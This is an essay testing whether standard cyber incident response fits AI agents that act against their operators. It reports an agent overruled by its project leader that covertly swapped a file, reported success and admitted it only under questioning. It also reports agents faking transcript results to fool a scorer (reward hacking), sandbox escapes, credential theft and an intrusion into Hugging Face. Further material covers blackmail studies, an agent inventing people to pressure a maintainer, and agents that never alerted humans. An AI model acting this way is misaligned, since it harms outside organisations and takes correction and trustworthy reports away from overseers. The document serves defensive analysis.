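# Does cybersecurity incident response fit an AI system acting against its own operators?

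## How cyber incident response works and what it assumes

Incident response is the routine an organisation follows to prepare for, detect, contain, remove and learn from a security incident. Hospitals, banks, libraries and government departments all have some version of it, usually with a team, a written plan and a list of people to call at night. The routine developed to deal with outsiders who break into an organisation's computers to steal, spy or extort.

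In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were AI models with tools and a task, working without a person approving each step. In such a case, it is natural to use the security team's existing incident response plan. Whether that plan fits depends on its assumptions, which the people who wrote it seldom had reason to state.

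### The lifecycle

The standard description comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes technical guidance for federal departments and anyone else who wants it. Cichonski, Millar and colleagues (2012), in *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which is Revision 2 of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, divided the work into four phases:

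1. preparation
2. detection and analysis
3. containment, eradication and recovery
4. post-incident activity

The third phase combines three quite different jobs. Containment stops the incident from spreading or doing further harm. Eradication removes its cause and every foothold it left. Recovery returns systems to service in a state that people can trust. The phases don't run in strict order. Handlers who are deleting malicious software from one machine often find it on another and go back to analysis, and they use the lessons of one incident to prepare for the next.

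In April 2025 NIST replaced this guide with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to the new guide, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two, but now they are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. Revision 3 therefore ties incident response to the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the old preparation phase, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from all six feed back into the process as soon as anyone learns them, instead of waiting for a meeting at the end. Revision 3 also drops most of the practical instructions, on the ground that techniques change too fast for a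 fixed text.

The rewrite kept the underlying sequence, and Nelson and colleagues include a table that matches each old phase to the new functions. The four phases are still the clearer guide for following a single incident from start to finish.

### A stolen password, phase by phase

Suppose a contractor maintains the payroll software of a medium-sized firm, and a criminal steals the contractor's password and uses it to plant ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for unlocking them. This is an ordinary case. Palmer (2026), in *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware*, reported research by the security company Sophos which found that phishing, password guessing and other attacks on logins had overtaken software flaws as the most common way in.

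The firm is invented, but the British Library, the UK's national library, suffered a similar attack in October 2023. According to its unusually frank report, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), investigators never proved how the attackers got in. They thought the most likely route was stolen credentials for a privileged account, and they traced the first unauthorised access to a server that the Library had set up partly for outside partners.

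Preparation happens long before an attack. The firm's leadership approves an incident response policy, and its provisions on authority matter most later. Cichonski and colleagues want the policy to state that the response team may confiscate or disconnect equipment and monitor suspicious activity. Without that authority, an analyst working at two in the morning has to find a director before unplugging a server. Security staff have no attack to go on yet, so they work from risk assessments. They store clean copies of operating systems and applications, make backups, record what normal network traffic looks like, and limit what the contractor's account can reach. The British Library had done some of this. In 2020 it introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password, for its cloud applications, but it left out its on-site servers for reasons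 of practicality and cost.

Detection begins when the criminal logs in. The evidence is thin at first, perhaps an alert from monitoring software or a log entry showing that the contractor's account has accessed servers it never used before. An analyst has to decide whether this means anything. Cichonski and colleagues suggest that detection may be the hardest task, because an organisation can receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day. If the activity meets criteria the firm set in advance, the analyst or a superior declares an incident, which starts the rest of the plan.

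The attack on the British Library shows how this can go wrong even with competent people in charge. Investigators later found the first sign of an outsider at 23:29 on 25 October. Monitoring software blocked suspicious activity at 00:21 that night, and at 01:15 the IT security manager received an alert, extended the block, ran a scan that found nothing and watched the logs. In the morning the infrastructure team studied the logs in detail, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. The alert was genuine, and two days later, at 01:30 on 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the network.

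At the firm, files are becoming unreadable and a ransom note has appeared. The person leading the response orders the contractor's account disabled and the infected servers cut off from the network, which the policy authorises them to do. Shutting down something the whole business depends on is a bigger decision, and Nelson and colleagues note that it may belong to the organisation's leadership. Where they can, handlers first copy the state of the affected machines, because investigators and perhaps a court will want it. Other staff notify regulators, the police and the people whose data the criminals took. At the Library, a member of the technology team found the network inaccessible at 07:35. The business continuity manager invoked the crisis plan at 09:15, and the senior crisis team met at 10:00 over WhatsApp because they had no email. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's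 technical authority on such attacks, joined a meeting that afternoon. The crisis command replaced normal management until mid-January.

During eradication, administrators delete the malicious software, close the accounts the criminal used and fix the weakness that let the criminal in. They also search machines that show no symptoms for traces found on the infected ones, such as the same file, network address or stolen login. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.

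To recover, the firm rebuilds its servers from clean copies and restores its data from backups, after checking the backups for tampering. The people responsible for each system confirm that it works, and the firm monitors its systems more closely than usual for a while. Recovery time depends heavily on what the attackers broke. The British Library had sound copies of its digital collections, but the attackers had destroyed many of the servers, and some of its older software would not run on modern replacements. According to *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), a report by Databarracks, which sells recovery services, the Library was still restoring systems more than two years later.

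The last step is a review, in which the firm's staff meet within several days of the end of the incident to establish what happened and what to change. The firm may also pass the criminal's traces to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings. The British Library published its review, and the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commended it for that openness. The ICO's *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) attributes the attack's escalation to an administrator account without multi-factor authentication. The Library's own review says only that the lack of multi-factor authentication likely contributed.

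### Five assumptions

The sequence above works because of certain facts about criminals, passwords and servers. NIST's guidance does not list these as assumptions, and it qualifies several of them, so attributing crude versions to it would be unfair. This section states each premise as a thoughtful responder might defend it.

**The adversary is external.** All seven examples of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give describe something an attacker does. The premise is not literally true, as NIST recognises. Cichonski and colleagues include misuse by authorised users among their categories, and insider threats are an old subject in security. A more defensible premise is that whoever is causing the harm either has no rightful place in the systems or can be removed without much disruption, so responders can separate the activity that belongs from the activity that doesn't, and stop the latter.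 The contractor's account fits this premise, because disabling it closes off one of the criminal's ways in and the firm loses only a few days of payroll maintenance.

NIST's definition of an incident is broader than its examples. The definition, which Nelson and colleagues take from a 2014 US statute, covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority". It also covers violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules, whoever commits them. An AI agent's violation of its operator's security policy would therefore already count as a cybersecurity incident, so any misfit lies in the response procedure that follows.

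**The victim wants to report.** Incident response assumes that the victim's interests mostly align with everyone else's, though many victims still keep quiet. The firm did not commit the crime, it needs outside help, and the law often requires it to notify people anyway. Reporting also helps its peers, because the same attackers tend to target many organisations at once. Nelson and colleagues add that attackers pay to develop or buy their methods, so each victim who shares a way of detecting those methods lowers the return on that investment.

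**Isolating hosts contains the threat.** A host is a single computer on a network. Responders assume that an intrusion is confined to particular machines and accounts, so cutting those off limits the damage. Isolation may not prevent all further harm. Cichonski and colleagues describe malicious software that regularly contacts another machine and destroys the data on the host's disk if a handler disconnects the network and the contact fails. Even then, the loss is limited to that disk. Responders isolate hosts mainly to gain time, since the attacker can no longer direct the attack while they work out what to do.

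**Known indicators reveal it.** An indicator of compromise is a recognisable trace of an intrusion, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, a network address or a stolen credential in use. Attackers reuse tools and infrastructure, so a trace that one victim records can expose the same attacker elsewhere. New methods leave no known trace, so Cichonski and colleagues caution against filtering alerts down to familiar categories. They recommend learning what normal activity looks like and investigating departures from it. In its strong form, then, the premise is that an intrusion will either match something on record or look out of place. The British Library's cleared alert shows that it can be hard to judge what looks out of place, even with an ordinary human intruder.

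**There is a clean version to restore.** People rarely state this assumption, perhaps because it is so often true of ordinary software. A vendor can supply a fresh copy of an operating system, and last month's backup predates last week's break-in. The assumption requires three things: an earlier state exists that the cause of the incident had not touched, somebody can tell which state that is, and restoring it removes the cause. For the second, Nelson and colleagues tell responders to check backups for indicators of compromise before using them. They also say responders may need to replace the physical machines when a very skilled attacker's methods remain partly hidden. Replacing the machines is expensive, but it still provides a clean system.

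### When the threat is the operator's own model

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until its outputs score well on examples and tests, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. From time to time they save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model, including many copies at once.

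On its own, a model only produces output, usually text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and gives it a task. The surrounding software reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a file, running a program or fetching a web page, and feeds the results back in. The model then produces its next command, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times without anyone approving the individual steps. An agent can reach only what its available network connections and credentials allow, and many of those come from its operator, the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for it.

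AI developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from other systems. The sandbox is frequently where the agent normally works, before anyone suspects it of anything. Incident responders use the word a little differently. Cichonski and colleagues describe a sandbox as a place to which a team may divert a known attacker in order to watch what the attacker does.

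A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and operators did not intend. It acts against its operator when this misalignment leads it to take steps that the operator has forbidden, or plainly would forbid, with no outsider directing it. The model need not be malicious or conscious. An agent can break into a system while finishing a task its operator set. Acting against an operator also need not amount to loss of control, which is far more extreme. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that its operator shuts down within the hour does not meet this definition, though it may have done real damage first.

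Two similar cases are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, an outsider misuses a model. *3AM Hits European Schools*, which Baciu wrote for the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, describes a ransomware attack on schools carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent. However capable the agent was, the schools faced an external adversary with a new tool, so the old premises apply about as well as before. In the second, an outsider hides instructions in a web page so that somebody else's agent will follow them. The agent then works against its operator, but the old premises still largely apply because there is an attacker to find and shut out.

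The other similar case is the ordinary software fault. A badly written script that deletes a database also harms its owner without any intruder. But the script follows fixed instructions, so engineers can reproduce the failure, correct the faulty line and confirm the repair. Microsoft points out in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that this method fails with models, because the same prompt may give a different result tomorrow and the cause may be a mixture of training data, context and user input instead of one defect. This is true of AI products generally, including those that only give bad answers. Agents are more troublesome because, unlike a faulty script, they choose their steps in pursuit of a goal and may try another route when one is blocked.

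In the first hour, responders may be unable to tell whether they are facing a credential thief, a software fault or a misaligned model, since each can show up as a valid credential being used strangely at night. But the remedies differ. Resetting credentials shuts out a thief, and undoing the latest software change may fix a fault, but neither changes the weights of a misaligned model.

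## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of AI models acting against their operator began as a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and ran them in sandboxes that were supposed to have no route to the internet. Some of the agents found a way to communicate with each other and then a way out of the sandboxes. Over the weekend of 11 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

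Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first warning signs in the spring to the clean-up in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a shorter period but draws on the agents' own reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

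| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for each other in an internal package repository |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository |
| 26 June | Agents make themselves administrators of the repository |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the repository offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
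| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure |

### From a missing file to a message board

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a spreadsheet task that it could not do, because the task depended on files stored online and the agent had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package repository, which agents used to install software without going online. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a file, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

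By 26 May agents had found, partly by using information on the board, a flaw that let them use the repository as a relay to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym tasks used a different flaw to gain administrator rights over the repository, and for the next week they ran their own programs on it. Their traffic eventually overloaded it. OpenAI's responders investigated the outage, found the compromise and switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the board. Testing resumed the next day.

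The rebuild did not change the models. During the weeks when the board and the internet route existed, OpenAI had trained the model that later did most of the damage. OpenAI's researchers found in training records that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing infrastructure they should not have touched, and that such probing became more common as one training run went on. They also found agents improvising ways to message each other. OpenAI thinks this probably made it easier for the agents to come up with a message board during the July tests.

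### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents were online again within the first minutes of 8 July. That evening an agent with an impossible task created folders in the new repository and used the folder names as messages. This became the agents' main message board, and within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Agents also took over an exposed test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI.

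Several agents had by now inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials for the company's production systems. Another agent reproduced the attack and shared the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

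At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but could not establish what it was. OpenAI had not yet connected its tests with the intrusion when the agents stopped. The remaining agents continued copying private code and data until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

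OpenAI found that, by then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it did not know whose agents they were.

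### Acts against OpenAI and acts against outsiders

OpenAI was both a victim of the agents and the source of the attack on others, so it helps to separate what the agents did to OpenAI from what they did to others.

The outsiders were Hugging Face, the users whose exposed credentials the agents used, Modal's customer, and a user of another service, which OpenAI does not name. The agents used that user's account to store stolen data and tools. Modal's platform was not compromised.

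The acts against OpenAI started earlier and went on longer than those against Hugging Face. Besides compromising the repository and escaping their sandboxes, agents planted an altered copy of trusted test software in the repository on 9 July, so that the systems they had been told to attack would load it and become easy targets. OpenAI found no sign that any system loaded it. On 13 July, as the Hugging Face attack was winding down, agents stole the key that the rebuilt repository used to sign its credentials and forged administrator rights for themselves.

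The most serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems came on 19 July. Agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to take control of the machine hosting the repository, then moved into connected systems. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository and used them to regain administrator access. Agents gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. At 17:34 UTC an agent solved its assigned security challenge, and three minutes later OpenAI's responders began shutting the tests down.

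OpenAI describes the planted software and the events of 19 July as separate from the chain of actions that led to Hugging Face. That seems right for those acts, but the agents could reach Hugging Face only because they had first defeated OpenAI's controls. A responder who treated the repository compromise as purely internal would have missed that it led to Hugging Face.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

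The agent counts come from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering 26 June to 13 July. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes while it works). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

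For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity and invited the investigators back to study a much larger set. To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, searched for the agent behind each one, and found it for 99. The extra access also changed their findings, as they first learned on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some of the command results in their own transcripts.

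The larger set solved the sampling problem but was harder to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and judged the conduct they reviewed too charitably. The investigators found no outright lies, but they were not confident they would have noticed any. They also could not run the main model themselves.

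OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. I trust their broad picture of the agents' conduct more than any particular percentage. For the events of May and 19 July, and for how well OpenAI responded, the public has only OpenAI's account.

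### What the agents wanted

In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must build a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, the agent may use only the specified vulnerability, and any other route counts as a failure.

Many of the tasks were probably hopeless. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model in its internal tests. Those tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had very large reasoning budgets, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

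According to both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat by earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. The accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The second explanation makes more sense given that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held its source code or records of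 earlier test runs. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

Wijk and colleagues measured the motives by having an analysis agent label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose. Still, OpenAI offers no comparable count, and the investigators' account is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had their answers kept going.

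The difference matters to a responder because an agent trying to get an answer key has little reason to continue once it has one, while an agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to tamper with its operator's records. Agents tried to tamper with records in many ways. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked command results, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

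Some agents whose budgets were nearly exhausted also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back from particular steps. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

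The agents did many of the things a hostile intruder would do, but they did them to pass a test. Neither account describes a wish to harm OpenAI or Hugging Face.

### A research model under test

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was running without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Neither model had the standing instructions that OpenAI gives to its products. Both were working on tasks that required them to attack something.

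The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's AI assistant would act against the company. OpenAI later built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that its normal product setup could reduce such compromises more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own products. Even if they are confirmed, a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk for an operator that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

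The research setting is much less reassuring for AI developers, because they have to test new models on their own infrastructure before release, often with safeguards removed. The July incident happened in the kind of environment where developers should expect to first encounter a dangerous model.

### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the company's Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models did not need to escape the test environment, because a testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

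The three models behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued anyway, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real, but concluded again that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in.

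Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also identified two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The revised view fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how Claude reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 continued once it knew they were real.

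Meta had a similar case with the same testing partner, Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. Irregular replied that this was the fault Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

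There is less evidence about Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) relays a claim by the research firm Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox developed by the UK's AI institute. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international incident database, attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and lists no direct harm.

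The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

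AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 is not comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic was searching for rare, accidental openings to the internet, while AISI had given every agent open access and a hard problem.

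## Attacker, insider or accident

In July 2026 the same group of agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI. Hugging Face faced an attack from outside and could respond much as it would to any other. Its staff closed the security holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and, according to Hugging Face's disclosure, reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI had no outsider to remove, because the agents were running on its own machines, on tasks it had set, with a login it had given them.

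Security teams usually sort incidents by who caused them and how that party got access, because both affect what the team does next. Five categories cover most cases.

| Category | Meaning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Someone with no right to be in the systems | Shut the attacker out, close the way in, warn others |
| Malicious insider | Someone with legitimate access who knowingly abuses it | Withdraw access, preserve evidence, investigate, then dismiss or prosecute |
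| Negligent insider | Someone with legitimate access who breaks the rules through carelessness or for convenience | Undo the damage, retrain the person, make the mistake harder to repeat |
| Compromised account | An outsider using a legitimate user's login | Reset the login, trace the outsider, treat the account's owner as a witness |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended, such as a faulty update | Repair the fault, restore service, review how it happened |

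A simpler distinction than the table's is between adversarial and accidental incidents. In an adversarial incident, something is working against the defenders and may adapt to what they do. In an accidental one, the cause doesn't react to the repair, so responders can fix it and move on. The July incident had features of both. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack anyone, so it began as an accident. But two days after responders had rebuilt the package repository and closed the agents' route to the internet, agents found another route. These agents came from newly started tests and were not retaliating, but that made little difference to the people defending the repository.

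### Where the assumption of an outsider fails

An intrusion normally begins when somebody crosses a boundary, and security teams build their alarms and procedures around that moment. An agent starts inside that boundary. When OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May, they used the login they already had, so there was no break-in to detect. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center analysis for security staff, summarizes the problem as "There was no external adversary."

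The assumption also affects how people respond to an alarm. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to something scanning its research network. OpenAI's responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Responders took the repository offline only eight days later, after it had crashed.

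OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. Perhaps scanning a network seemed normal for an agent in a hacking test. Responders probably wouldn't have given the same advice if they had traced the scan to a stranger. They had correctly identified its source, and that seems to have made the scan look less urgent.

Ordinary security tools still detected the agents when they eventually crossed boundaries. SANS Internet Storm Center describes the agents' techniques as mundane and their speed and autonomy as new. In the July case, the lack of an outside attacker delayed the response but did not prevent detection. An agent that never exceeds its permissions would be harder to catch, because it may do nothing that triggers an intrusion alarm.

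### How far the insider comparison goes

Security specialists can reasonably reply that they have dealt with untrustworthy insiders for decades. Organisations limit what each employee can reach, split sensitive jobs between two people, record what authorised users do, and withdraw access when someone's conduct becomes suspicious. None of these measures requires an outside attacker. After the incident, the SANS Internet Storm Center similarly recommended giving software accounts as little access as possible, making their credentials expire quickly, and watching for accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless human.

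Measures that limit an insider's opportunities transfer well to AI agents, since they work whatever the insider is. Much of the rest of an insider-threat programme relies on the insider being a person.

Investigators of human insiders look for motives such as grievances, debts and divided loyalties, which tend to build up over months and leave signs outside work. The July agents acquired their motives from their tasks, within hours, and in hundreds of copies at once. They had other motives besides obtaining the scorer and solutions. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had labelled, 66 mentioned acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically and 21 wanted to help other agents. An operator would learn little about such motives from the model's past record alone, and would do better to check which tasks are impossible and which reward cheating.

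Deterrence works on people who fear losing a job, a reputation or their freedom. The agents' reasoning shows little sign of a comparable fear. One agent still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run early for the sake of an experiment. It hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Agents did respond to the prospect of a failing score. One built a tool to send information about the scorer back to the board, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged that tampering was too risky for its own task. Many others held back flags they had obtained improperly because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. But the threat of detection mainly led agents to look for ways to fake their transcripts.

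An insider case usually ends with dismissal, which removes the employee along with their intentions. Ending an agent's run removes only one copy. The agent that started the main message board passed a file of its findings to a newer copy with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer copy went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Retiring a whole model may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different model from the one that had done most of the damage reused leftover keys that still worked.

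An investigator can normally interview a suspected employee, but Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Even if they could have, a fresh copy would have known nothing about the incident beyond the records they showed it. They relied instead on the reasoning text that agents wrote as they acted. Unlike an interview, this text didn't require anyone to reconstruct events from memory, which is an advantage, but it may not reflect everything that influenced the agent's actions.

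The biggest difference is that there are many copies of the same model. A rule that two people must approve a sensitive change works because the second person probably doesn't share the first person's motive and may report it. Copies of a model share their training, and in July over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A few raised concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

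### Testing models as insiders

Anthropic had tested AI models as insiders a year before the July incident. Its study *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as agents with tools and a goal. The scenarios were designed so that a harmful act was the only way to achieve the goal or avoid replacement. In the best-known one, the model discovered that the person about to replace it was having an affair.

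The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's main finding, that models from every developer resorted in at least some cases to "malicious insider behaviors" such as blackmail and leaking secrets to competitors. Fortune (2025) gave blackmail rates for five of the models: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

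Anthropic called the setup of that last experiment "extremely contrived", and the blackmail scenario is open to a similar objection. Real employees with a grievance can complain, ask for help or do nothing. When researchers remove the harmless ways of succeeding, a high rate of blackmail shows that a model can choose it, but gives very little evidence of how often a deployed agent would.

Another objection is that the models were playing a part. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI characters behave in its training data. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explains the conduct but doesn't make it harmless, because an agent with access to real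 email can send a real threat while treating the situation as fiction. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation, but its malicious package still ran on 15 real systems.

Later training reduced the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations cut its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement, with far less data, from conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment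 evaluation.

A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to the test can improve the score without making the model behave much better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, from the later generation, continued in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests after recognising that it had entered a real company's systems.

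In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since tested new scenarios, with models acting as research agents in a simulated AI laboratory. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader overruled it and restricted its right to post objections. Gemini then swapped an input file, without breaking into anything, so that the training run would finish normally but not make the intended change. It reported a success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions about the run.

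Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Open disobedience was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the experiment in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. An agent that disobeys openly is a far smaller problem for a responder, because the team at least knows the state of its systems.

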